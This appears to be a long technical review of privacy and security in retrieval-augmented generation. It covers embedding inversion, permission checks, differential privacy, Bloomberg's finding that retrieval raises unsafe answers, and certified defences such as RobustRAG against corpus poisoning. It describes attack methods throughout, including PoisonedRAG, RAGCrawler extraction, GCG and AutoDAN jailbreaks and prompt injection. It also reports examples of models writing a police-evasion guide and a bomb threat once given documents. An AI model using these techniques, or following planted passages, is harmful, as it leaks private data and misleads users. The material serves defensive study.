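Someone who steals a database of embeddings may be able to recover private text without the original files. Because an embedding preserves much of a text's meaning, software can guess the text, calculate the guess's embedding, compare it with the stolen one and keep improving the guess. Tran and colleagues mention a related attack that turns averaged question embeddings into passages for corpus poisoning. The recovered text may be incomplete or inexact, but it can still cause harm if it includes a person's name and diagnosis.

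This attack usually requires access to the database, so restricting the assistant's answers does not prevent it. Companies should protect stored embeddings as carefully as the documents they represent.

### Why many remedies disappoint

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 papers on privacy in RAG, selected from 388 search results. In many of them, researchers promise to prevent leakage without specifying which kind. A remedy protects only the stages after it. For example, removing patients' names before indexing protects every later stage, but a doctor can then no longer search by name. If the search needs the names, the protection has to come after retrieval.

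The review also found that many proposed remedies are not yet mature. Its search ended in July 2025 and included preprints only if they were more than a year old, so it does not cover the newest attacks, such as RAGCrawler.

In tests by Qi, Zhang and colleagues, telling the generator not to repeat retrieved passages reduced the share of text they could reconstruct only from 88.9% to 87.6%. Combining the instruction with a change in how the model processes the order of its input reduced the share to 52.3%, which is still a serious leak.

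Zeng and colleagues tried summarising the passages before the generator received them. This cut untargeted extraction by about half, but targeted attacks on the emails recovered slightly more personal details than before, because a good summary keeps the details relevant to the query.

Some measures meant to solve other problems make extraction easier. RAGCrawler's coverage rose when the target system reworded questions before searching, because the clearer wording retrieved more varied documents. Retrieving more passages can weaken corpus poisoning, but it raised coverage of the COVID-19 papers from about 28% with five documents per question to over 60% with 20.

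### Checking permissions before retrieval

Suppose Amina works in human resources and Ben works in sales. Both ask the company's assistant, which uses *k* = 2, why a building project is late.

| Passage | Score | Amina may read it | Ben may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Personnel file: the project manager is recovering from surgery | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| B. Project log: a supplier delivered late | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
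| C. Meeting minutes: the new completion date is in June | 0.79 | Yes | Yes |

If the company filters only the finished answer, the generator receives both A and B whichever employee asks. Ben's draft answer might attribute the delay to a late delivery and the manager's operation. The filter has to recognise that the operation is confidential and that Ben is not allowed to know about it. It could miss a paraphrase such as "the manager is unwell". Blocking the whole answer would also withhold the information about the supplier, and Ben might infer from the refusal that the corpus contains something sensitive.

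If the system checks permissions before retrieval, it searches only the files that each person may read. Amina's prompt then contains passages A and B, while Ben's contains B and C. No wording of Ben's question can make the generator reveal the personnel file, which passage A comes from, because the generator never receives it. The check has to happen inside the search, because if the system selected the best two passages first and then removed A, Ben would get only B and miss C.

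Xu and colleagues list systems of this kind, including one that rechecks permission at every step when the search follows links between records. These systems rely on the company's permissions being correct, so if someone has accidentally shared the personnel folder with all staff, Ben will get passage A. Permission checks also cannot stop users from copying what they are allowed to read, and they add little protection to a public assistant whose users all have the same rights. In that case, the company has to keep secret documents out of the corpus or limit what the answers reveal.

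### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record hardly changes what a system is likely to answer. For a system *M*, any answer *y*, and two corpora 𝒟 and 𝒟′ that differ by one record, its basic form is

$$\Pr[M(\mathcal{D}) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\mathcal{D}') = y]$$

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At an ε of 0.1, adding one record to the corpus can make an answer at most about 11% more likely. Someone guessing from even odds whether the record is in the corpus would then be right at most 52.5% of the time.

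One way to limit what an answer reveals about any single document is to give many copies of the generator different passages and have them vote on each word of the answer. Software adds random noise to the vote counts before picking the winner. Suppose there are 20 copies, and 15 have passages that list nausea as a side effect of a drug. The noise will rarely change that result. If only one passage gives a particular patient's dose, that dose gets one vote, which is too few to stand out from the noise.

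This protects the patient, but it would also suppress a leave policy that appears in only one file. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about what many records have in common but works badly for looking up a single document. The loss of accuracy depends on ε and on how many records contain the fact.

Repeated questions weaken the differential privacy guarantee. In the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up, so 100 answers at 0.1 each give a total of 10, which is too high to rule out almost certain guesses. One alternative is to apply differential privacy once, when creating an artificial corpus, and answer every question from that corpus. Xu and colleagues include such a system in their survey. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) also proposes replacing private documents with artificial ones. However, answers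 from an artificial corpus cannot reliably give the exact terms of a real contract.

### Before indexing and after a leak

Permission rules are easiest to set before a company indexes its documents. The indexing software has to open each file anyway, so it can record who may read the file and attach that rule to every passage it extracts. Adding the rules later means tracing each passage back to its source. That can be difficult if the system has merged passages from several files into a summary, because different people may have been allowed to read each file. The company may have to rebuild the index.

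Deleting a file or restricting access to it does not protect its contents if a copy remains in an index or a cache. Tran and colleagues cite the *ConfusedPilot* experiments, in which Microsoft's Copilot revealed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

As with the Copilot leaks, a later repair cannot recover documents that someone has already copied, or make an employer forget an applicant's diagnosis. The owner of a leaked password can change it, but replacing stolen embeddings does not help because the thief still has the old set. When the attacker has asked only ordinary questions, the company may not be able to tell which customers or patients to warn.

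## Bloomberg's safety tests: why results for a model alone do not carry over to RAG

A language model that refuses a harmful question may answer it once a RAG system adds documents to the prompt, even if nobody has tampered with the documents. Researchers at Bloomberg, the financial data company, found this in tests of eleven models (An, Zhang and Dredze, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, 2025). Indira Saravanan and Fraser, in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), credit them as the first to show that RAG can make answers more harmful without malicious interference.

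The study appeared in April 2025, 17 months after the general release of Microsoft 365 Copilot and 11 months after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. Unlike prompt injection, this class of weakness was apparently not public before either release. The Bloomberg team tested neither product and documented no harm to users.

### Eleven models with and without retrieval

The team collected 5,592 harmful questions from public test sets, in 16 categories ranging from malware to tailored financial advice. They assumed no system should answer any of them. The corpus was English Wikipedia, split into 20.5 million passages. For each question, the retriever, BM25, selected five passages. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question instead of comparing embeddings.

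Each model answered every question twice, first from its own knowledge and then with the five passages and an instruction to use only those. In a third version the model could use both, which made almost no difference. The table gives the share of answers classified as unsafe by Llama Guard 2, a language model trained for this task. "Harmful passages" means that at least one of the five contained a harmful answer to the question, which happened for 5.3% of questions. The last column is an estimate, the average of the two columns before it weighted by how often each case occurred.

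| Model | No retrieval | Safe passages | Harmful passages | All questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
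| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

With retrieval, the share of harmful questions to which Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers rose from about 0.3% to about 9.2%. The number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16.

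Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers stayed close to zero, and Zephyr, a version of Mistral without its safety training, was already so unsafe that retrieval changed little. Gemma-7B seemed to improve, but mostly because it was bad at using documents. On 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while the other models refused less than 5%. Claude had the highest accuracy, 77.8%, so trouble using documents doesn't explain its low rate of unsafe answers.

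Apart from Gemma, the models ranked in much the same order with and without retrieval, and An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. That works as a rough guide, but testing without retrieval can miss large differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B all gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval, but with it the two Llama models did so about nine times as often as Claude.

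The exact percentages depend on the automatic judge. Llama Guard 2 agreed with another judge on 85% of answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser later compared three automatic judges and found large differences by subject. On questions about fraud, one flagged 14.8% of answers and another 0.2%. If a judge made the same mistakes with and without RAG, those mistakes alone could not have produced the increase. But a judge might be more likely to flag an answer that discusses documents on a dangerous subject than a short refusal.

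What counts as unsafe also depends on the system's purpose. An and colleagues categorize answering legal questions as a violation, but they point out that a system that searches legal statutes may be meant to answer them.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

The harmful passages were mostly encyclopedia articles about well-known malware. They sharply raised the risk of an unsafe answer, but they were rare, so 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from questions with only safe passages. Removing every harmful passage from the corpus would have prevented at most about 18% of the unsafe answers.

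In one example, the researchers asked for a guide to evading the police in a car chase. Llama-3-8B refused when it had no documents. Given five harmless passages about car chases and related subjects, it wrote the guide, though most of the advice was not in the passages. One passage described GPS trackers that police use to follow fleeing cars, and the guide recommended these to the driver as a way to escape. That advice is useless, and the guide also suggested surrendering, so an answer that counts as unsafe may not help an offender.

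An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a question asked without documents, but not a request to summarise documents about the same subject. Once the model starts summarising, it would then fill the gaps from its own knowledge. They did not test this explanation.

Bloomberg's researchers tested how closely models kept to the documents by asking harmless questions with five irrelevant passages. A model that followed the instruction to use only the passages should have got every question wrong. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, so it was using its own knowledge. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, yet it ignored the same instruction when it wrote the car-chase guide. Following the instruction on harmless questions therefore did not guarantee that a model would follow it on harmful ones.

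A single passage changed the models' behaviour, and more passages tended to make it worse. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also found that one retrieved document had an effect, and more accurate retrieval did not prevent it. Answers to harmless prompts did not become significantly less safe.

Later experiments varied the documents to find out what causes the change. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had eight open models fetch a web page and use it to answer a harmful request, then rated the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with a page that supported the harmful act. Even a page that warned against the act raised the average to 2.25, while pages on unrelated subjects lowered it to 1.72.

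In one case, a page for fire wardens about evacuation and reporting led a model to write a detailed bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. When the researchers hid the words that identified the subject, refusals returned. This suggests that a page's topic triggers the answer, whatever the page recommends. Warning pages had a much smaller effect on some commercial models, at less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet.

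Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that safe documents had less influence. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, articles on the same subject without the answer, or random articles. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the article contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions on its own and 41.3% with such an article. With articles on the same subject that lacked the answer, three models were about as harmful as they were on their own or less so, Phi-4 was slightly more harmful, and only Qwen 2.5 7B was clearly more harmful.

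Safe documents can make some, but not all, models less safe. Models gave the fewest unsafe answers when given random articles, often because they replied that the documents did not contain the information. Such a reply counts as safe in a test, but the same model may answer when the system retrieves an article that does contain the information.

### Why jailbreaks found without retrieval failed

Retrieval made the models easier to misuse with plain questions, but it also made some sophisticated attacks fail. An and colleagues tested two automated red-teaming methods, GCG and AutoDAN, which search for text that can be added to a question to make a model answer when it would otherwise refuse. Both methods need full access to the model. The team used 50 harmful questions that Llama-3-8B refused with and without retrieval, and another 50 for Mistral-V0.3.

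The jailbreak methods often succeeded against Llama-3-8B without retrieval, but most of the same prompts failed when the researchers added documents. Each jailbreak is tuned to one exact prompt, and the retrieved passages change that prompt.

The team then tuned the attacks with five retrieved passages in the prompt. This worked better, but the success rate still dropped in the final test. The retriever searches with everything the user submits, including the text added by the attack, so the finished attack retrieved different passages from those used to tune it. An and colleagues suggest tuning each attack against many sets of documents, or repeating the search at every step, which would be slow.

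Eight of the eleven models were less safe with retrieval than without it when asked plain questions. A red team that only reuses its jailbreaks may see fewer of them succeed once retrieval is added and conclude that retrieval has made the model safer.

### RAGStress: accuracy with damaged documents

Results for a model alone can mislead about accuracy as well as about harmful answers. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) measured how accuracy changes when documents contain errors. These errors imitate those that build up in a neglected corpus, such as outdated facts and typing mistakes, whereas PoisonedRAG's planted passages were designed to deceive.

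The researchers turned each of 14,042 multiple-choice questions into a short reference document that stated the answer. They then had Claude 3 Haiku write twelve damaged versions of each, covering four kinds of error at three levels of severity. This gave a corpus of 182,546 documents. Five models answered 700 of the questions, and in each test the retriever could select only documents with one kind and severity of error. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over severity:

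| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 78.6% | 86.7% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean documents | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Wrong answer in place of the right one | 74.7% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Right answer, then a contradiction | 89.2% | 51.0% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Wrong digits | 96.2% | 92.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
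| Added off-topic text | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Clean and damaged documents mixed | 95.0% | 82.4% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

The five models scored almost the same with clean documents, so a buyer who tested only on those would have no reason to prefer one. With documents that contradicted themselves, their scores differed by up to 57.5 points. Accuracy without retrieval did not predict how the models ranked with flawed documents. Qwen3-32B beat Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points without retrieval, but trailed it by 45 points when the documents gave wrong answers.

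The models ran through different providers' interfaces, which may have affected the scores, and Opus 4.6 oddly did worse without retrieval than the older Sonnet 4. But the finding does not depend on Opus, because Qwen also beat DeepSeek R1 by six points without retrieval and trailed it by 20 when the documents contained wrong answers.

Severity mattered less than the kind of error, except that moderate contradictions lowered scores more than obvious ones for four of the five models. Sonnet 4, for example, scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions and about 56% with subtle or obvious ones. No human checked the severity labels, so this difference may result from how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the documents.

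The good results for wrong digits probably overstate how well most real systems would do. The damaged document still named the correct option by its letter, and the test scored only the letter. When an employee asks about parental leave, there are no lettered options, so if the file has 2 weeks instead of 20, the system will probably answer 2 weeks.

In the mixed test, about 79% of the retrieved documents were damaged. Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse than with no documents. The other three models still did better with retrieval, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 32 points.

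### When a failing model declines to answer

A wrong answer does more harm than an admission that the system does not know. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how often each occurs in a small system that could run on a home computer. The system ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on a machine with 8 GB of memory and retrieved three passages per question. Software altered passages after retrieval by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not". The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages or else reply that it had too little information.

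| Altered passages | Correct answers lost | False detail repeated | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column of results covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with unaltered passages. When all three passages were altered, the model failed to answer 72% of these questions correctly, and it declined to answer far more often than it repeated a false detail. Users could still see a false detail when the model declined, because 57.6% of the answers that repeated one also included a statement that the model had too little information.

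The experiment used only 37 different questions, and the true figure for three altered passages could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 92%. The rows also cover partly different questions, because the software could alter a passage only if it found a suitable name, number or verb. An earlier version of the study had a worse problem, a programming error that put an altered passage in the supposedly clean baseline. Fasolino reran the experiment and withdrew several claims, including a ranking of the three kinds of alteration.

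The new version includes comparisons without tampering. The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages and 77.6% with clean ones, so retrieval made it slightly less accurate on facts it had already learned. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer all 147 times. The instruction to use only the passages stopped it from giving answers it had learned, and presumably also from using them to reject a false passage. Retrieval's benefits and harms would balance differently on a company's private files, which the model was not trained on.

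Other models respond differently when retrieval fails. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that could refuse a request and explain why. The tool cut invented answers to unanswerable questions by 84% with Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. It helped little with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory. Those two responded better to an instruction in the developer's system prompt.

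### Tests on models from 2026

The models in the Bloomberg study date from 2023 and 2024, and none of the later studies repeats its experiment on the strongest models of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the study's questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They asked researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.

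Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, come closest. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first directly and then through five software packages that turn a model into a scientific assistant. These packages add instructions, tools and repeated model calls, so the results do not isolate the effect of retrieval.

One package, DrugAgent, raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 2% to 72%. The increase was 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and zero for GPT-6-Luna, the newest model. None of the other packages raised GPT-6-Luna's rate either.

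But an adaptive attack, which rewords each request based on the model's earlier replies, succeeded against GPT-6-Luna on 2% of requests when the model was alone and on 8% to 30% inside the packages. One package had the opposite effect on GPT-5.2, lowering the attack's success rate by 20 percentage points. Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of the packages caused the changes.

Training can reduce the problem. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small search agent by rewarding safe answers and penalizing unsafe search queries. Its harmful output fell by more than 90%, and it answered ordinary questions about as well as an agent trained only to be useful. Model makers could include such training before release, now that researchers have shown what ordinary safety training misses.

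### What a buyer can learn from a model maker's safety report

A buyer can use a safety report that covers only the model to rule out bad candidates. A model that answers many harmful questions on its own will probably do so in a RAG system, because An and colleagues found that many of the same questions drew unsafe answers in both settings. Differences between models are also informative, but only when they are large, as the three models that scored 0.3% show.

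The report cannot give the rate of unsafe answers in the buyer's own system, because that rate also depends on the documents, the instructions and the number of passages retrieved. High accuracy on general knowledge also cannot show how the model will handle an outdated policy or two files that contradict each other.

The buyer, or the company that builds the assistant, has to test the whole system. Asking the same harmful questions with retrieval on and off shows what retrieval changes. The test should also include ordinary questions, because otherwise a model like Gemma-7B will look safe just by refusing so much. The buyer can test accuracy by putting errors into copies of its own documents. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

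A small test can easily miss a rare failure. If a system answers 1% of harmful questions unsafely, a test with 100 harmful questions has a 37% chance of revealing no unsafe answers (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 300 questions, the chance falls to 5%.

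## RobustRAG: a defence with a provable guarantee

A defence that stops every attack in a test may still fail against the next one. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), for example, describes three layers of protection that cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79% to 1% on 100 questions but did not hold against an adaptive attacker. Certified robustness is meant to avoid this problem with a proof that the answer stays correct as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of passages, whatever those passages contain.

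Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the first RAG defence with a provable guarantee in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They posted it in May 2024, three months after the first version of PoisonedRAG. Their method, RobustRAG, gets a separate answer from each passage and combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one passage.

### From a described attack to a requirement

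An engineer cannot list every malicious passage that someone might write, but can specify how many a system must withstand. PoisonedRAG works by getting malicious passages retrieved into the prompt, so a defender can require that the answer still be correct if at most *m* of the *k* retrieved passages are malicious. The defender can then try to prove that the system meets this requirement for a given question.

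In every other respect, Xiang and colleagues assume a very strong attacker, who can write anything in the *m* passages and choose their rank. The attacker also knows the question, the corpus, the defence and the generator's weights.

Ordinary RAG offers no guarantee even for *m* = 1. The generator processes all the passages in one prompt, so one passage can change how it uses the others. CorruptRAG, for example, overrides correct passages with a single malicious one. If the generator processes each passage separately, a malicious passage can affect only the answer generated from that passage.

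No defence can meet the requirement for every *m*. Xiang and colleagues argue that useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person relying only on the passages could not tell which answer was right.

### A vote among ten passages

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the generator answers once from each of the *k* = 10 passages. Six answers are 1932, three are 1935 and one is 1928. The system answers 1932 because it has the most votes.

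An attacker who replaces one passage does the most damage by swapping a passage that supported 1932 for one that supports 1935. Each such swap takes a vote from the leading answer and adds one to the runner-up.

| Passages replaced | 1932 | 1935 | 1928 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1932 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1932 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1935 |

If the leader has *n₁* votes and the runner-up *n₂*, the leader is certain to win after *m* replacements when

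$$n_1 - m > n_2 + m, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

The lead here is three, which is more than two, so the result is safe against one malicious passage. A guarantee against two malicious passages would require a lead of more than four. The proof does not depend on what the malicious passages contain, because each has only one vote.

RobustRAG uses a vote like this for multiple-choice questions, with a slightly different rule. It defends mainly against an attacker who adds passages, which push the lowest-ranked honest ones out of the top *k*. Xiang and colleagues therefore count only the votes of the *k* − *m* passages that are sure to remain, and require a lead of more than *m*. In the bridge example, two added passages would push out the two lowest-ranked ones. The result is safe if both of those supported 1935, because the remaining votes are 6 to 1, but not if both supported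 1932, because the remaining votes are then 4 to 3.

### Combining answers in free text

A simple vote does not work for open questions, because it would count "1932" and "It opened to traffic in 1932" as different answers. RobustRAG has two ways of combining such answers.

The first uses keywords. Software discards answers of "I don't know", extracts the informative words and phrases from the rest, and counts how many answers contain each keyword. An answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, so repetition in a malicious passage doesn't raise the count further. The software then gives the generator the question and the keywords whose counts reach a threshold, but not the passages, and the generator writes the final answer.

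Suppose the threshold is three and the attacker controls one passage. Keywords that appear in three or more honest answers are always kept, and those that appear in one or none are always dropped, so the attacker can only change whether keywords that appear in exactly two are kept. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues run the generator on every possible combination of these borderline keywords and check that each resulting answer is correct. If there are more than 15 borderline keywords, they count the certification as failed, because 15 already give 32,768 combinations.

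The second method works while the generator is writing. At each step, the generator uses each passage separately to calculate a probability for every possible next token. RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. A probability cannot exceed 1, so one malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the honest passages give "1932" a total of 6.2 and the runner-up 1.4, one malicious passage cannot change the choice.

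For longer texts, RobustRAG also requires the highest-scoring token to lead the second by a minimum margin. If it doesn't, the system uses the token that the generator would have chosen without any passages, which the attacker cannot influence.

### What the certified figures cover

The main tests used RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, in a multiple-choice and an open version. Xiang and colleagues took 100 questions from each, retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search, and assumed that the attacker could add one passage. Certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on the multiple-choice questions and, for the two open models, 31% to 38% on the open questions. The table gives some of the results.

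| Questions | Generator and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Llama 2 7B, vote | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Open | Mistral 7B, keywords | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Open | Mistral 7B, probabilities | 69% | 62% | 37% |
| Open | Llama 2 7B, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Open | Llama 2 7B, probabilities | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| Open | GPT-3.5, keywords | 65% | 56% | 38% |

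A certified accuracy of 38% means that for 38 of the 100 questions, no single added passage can make the answer wrong. With so few questions, the figure for similar questions in general could plausibly be between 28% and 48%. The defence reduced accuracy only slightly in most of these tests, but GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by nine percentage points on the open questions.

The other 62% of answers may also withstand attacks. With Llama 2 and keywords, accuracy under prompt injection attacks was 64%, the same as without an attack, although the certified figure was only 34%. The attack success rate fell from 97% to 12%. Stronger attacks might bring accuracy closer to 34%, or the proof may be too cautious. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

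Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, and a user cannot check it for a particular answer. The calculation requires the honest passages and the correct answer, and a system has neither when someone asks a real question.

Certified accuracy is lower against an attacker who edits existing pages instead of adding new ones, because such an attacker can remove the best honest passage as well as the lowest-ranked one. For Mistral, it falls from 71% to 59% on multiple choice and from 38% to 28% on open questions with keywords. This stronger attacker is the relevant one for pages the public can edit, such as the forum threads that deep-research agents keep retrieving.

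The certificate also covers only the final answer. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that in RobustRAG the generator still reads each raw passage, including poisoned ones. If the generator could also send emails or open web addresses, it might act on a planted instruction before any vote.

### Ten short calls instead of one long one

With ten passages, the keyword method calls the generator ten times and then once more for the final answer. Each of the first ten calls processes only one passage, so the method takes less than eleven times as long as ordinary RAG. On a single graphics processor, it took 1.6 to 3.7 times as long, and the probability method took 1.2 to 2.9 times as long.

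The probability method is much more expensive with a model available only through a provider's API. Xiang and colleagues did not run it on GPT-3.5 because each call would have returned the probabilities for only one token, so a 20-token answer from ten passages would have taken 200 calls.

### When the attacker has the majority

The proof does not bound the number of malicious passages the retriever will return. If PoisonedRAG's five planted passages fill all five places, each separate answer is based on a planted passage, and RobustRAG gives the attacker's false answer.

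With ten retrieved passages, RobustRAG's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA's multiple-choice questions stayed above 50% when three were malicious. On the open questions, it fell to zero when five were malicious, even though the other five were not.

The number of benign passages that answer the question matters more than *k*. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) examined Google Search results and found that, on average, only 26% of the documents for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word. Some of the others may have expressed it differently, but for many questions the correct answer can have only a small lead.

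RobustRAG cannot give a certificate for the leave policy that appears in only one file, because one planted passage is enough to produce a tie. It also would not have prevented Google's advice to eat rocks. If nine passages produce "I don't know" and a satirical article produces an answer, the keyword threshold drops so that the system can still answer, and it accepts the satirical answer.

Xiang and colleagues consider a small *m* realistic for web search because an attacker would have to get several pages past a search engine's ranking system. This is plausible for well-covered subjects. But RobustRAG counts passages, not authors, so a marketing firm with ten accounts, like those in the network Tang and colleagues mapped, can have ten votes. Counting coordinated accounts as one source, as Tang and colleagues propose, would make it safer to assume a small *m*.

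When planted passages outnumber clean ones, a defence without a provable guarantee may work better than RobustRAG. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) describes a filter that looks for groups of suspiciously similar passages. With ten planted passages for every clean one, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 18%.

### Questions that need several documents

Suppose someone asks which of two bridges opened first, and each date is in a different document. An ordinary RAG system puts both documents into one prompt, so the model can compare the dates. RobustRAG processes each document separately. Neither contains enough information to answer the question, so the model may output "I don't know" for both.

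Reading passages in small groups can help, but it weakens the protection. In groups of three, ten passages give only four answers, and one malicious passage spoils a quarter of them instead of a tenth. Groups of three recovered the seven percentage points that Mistral had lost with the probability method, but lowered certified accuracy. Grouping would help with the bridge question only if both documents landed in the same group.

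Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into parts and applying RobustRAG to each part. A question about two bridges, for example, could become one question about each. A guarantee for the whole answer would then be harder to get, because every part would need its own. If each of two parts had a 38% chance of a certified answer and the chances were independent, both would be certified about 14% of the time.

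It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy in practice. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the keyword method on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions designed to require several documents. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 55% to 44% with the Vicuna model but rose from 55% to 57% with Mistral. Perhaps many of the questions they used could be answered from one passage.

The loss is clearer in longer texts. When Mistral wrote short biographies, another model scored them 78 out of 100 with ordinary RAG, 65 with the keyword method and 71 with the better version of the probability method. A list of keywords leaves out most of the connections between the facts of a person's life.

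### ReliabilityRAG: choosing documents that agree

Shen and colleagues, whose team includes three of RobustRAG's developers, addressed this loss by using the separate answers only to choose documents. Their system, ReliabilityRAG, first gets an answer from each document and drops documents that produce "I don't know". A second, smaller model then checks every pair of remaining answers for contradictions, which takes up to 45 comparisons for ten documents. The system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked documents. The generator then reads all the chosen documents together, as in ordinary RAG.

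In the bridge example, the six documents that support 1932 would form the largest set. The generator could then write a whole paragraph about the bridge from all six.

The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which contained a prompt injection. The biographies have scores out of 100.

| Task | System | No attack | Attack in top-ranked document | Attack in lowest-ranked document |
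|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | Ordinary RAG | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| News questions | RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| News questions | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies | Ordinary RAG | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG, keywords | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG kept almost all of ordinary RAG's quality, including on biographies. But these results were measured against particular attacks and are not certified. ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's in several ways.

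If the contradiction check made no mistakes, malicious documents were in the minority, and all honest documents agreed with one another, the chosen set would contain exactly the honest documents. But honest documents sometimes conflict, as the current leave policy and the 2019 version do.

Shen and colleagues prove that, even if the check makes mistakes, the chance of a malicious document getting into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the error rates are low enough. The conditions are strict. With 20 documents, four of them malicious, the check must find a false contradiction between two honest answers less than 3.1% of the time. The model they used for the check is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, but those scores also count other kinds of mistake,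 so they don't show whether the model meets this condition.

The proof also assumes that mistakes on different pairs are independent. An attacker who finds a wording that hides the contradiction with one honest answer can probably hide it with similar honest answers too. In a simulation with independent mistakes and 5% false contradictions, malicious documents almost never got through until they made up about three of 10 documents or seven of 20. An attacker who exploited correlated mistakes could need fewer.

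Shen and colleagues reason that an attack must make the answer diverge from the honest ones to be worth anything, but some manipulations may do this without creating a contradiction. For example, two answers that recommend different brands of running shoe can both be true.

### Whether rank is evidence of trust

For larger searches, Shen and colleagues developed a version that repeatedly draws small samples of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones. In their tests, it drew 20 samples of two documents each from the top 50. The top-ranked document had about 10% of the total sampling weight, and the 50th had about 0.06%.

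If malicious documents have 10% of the weight, a draw of two documents has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of containing none of them. Shen and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 20 draws will then be clean with a probability of at least 97.86%. They present this as the chance of a robust answer, but that holds only if the step that combines the draws never fails. Otherwise, the probability has to be multiplied by that step's success rate.

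The weighting helps when the malicious document ranks low and hurts when it ranks high. With Mistral on the news questions, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time when the malicious document ranked last and 22% of the time when it ranked first.

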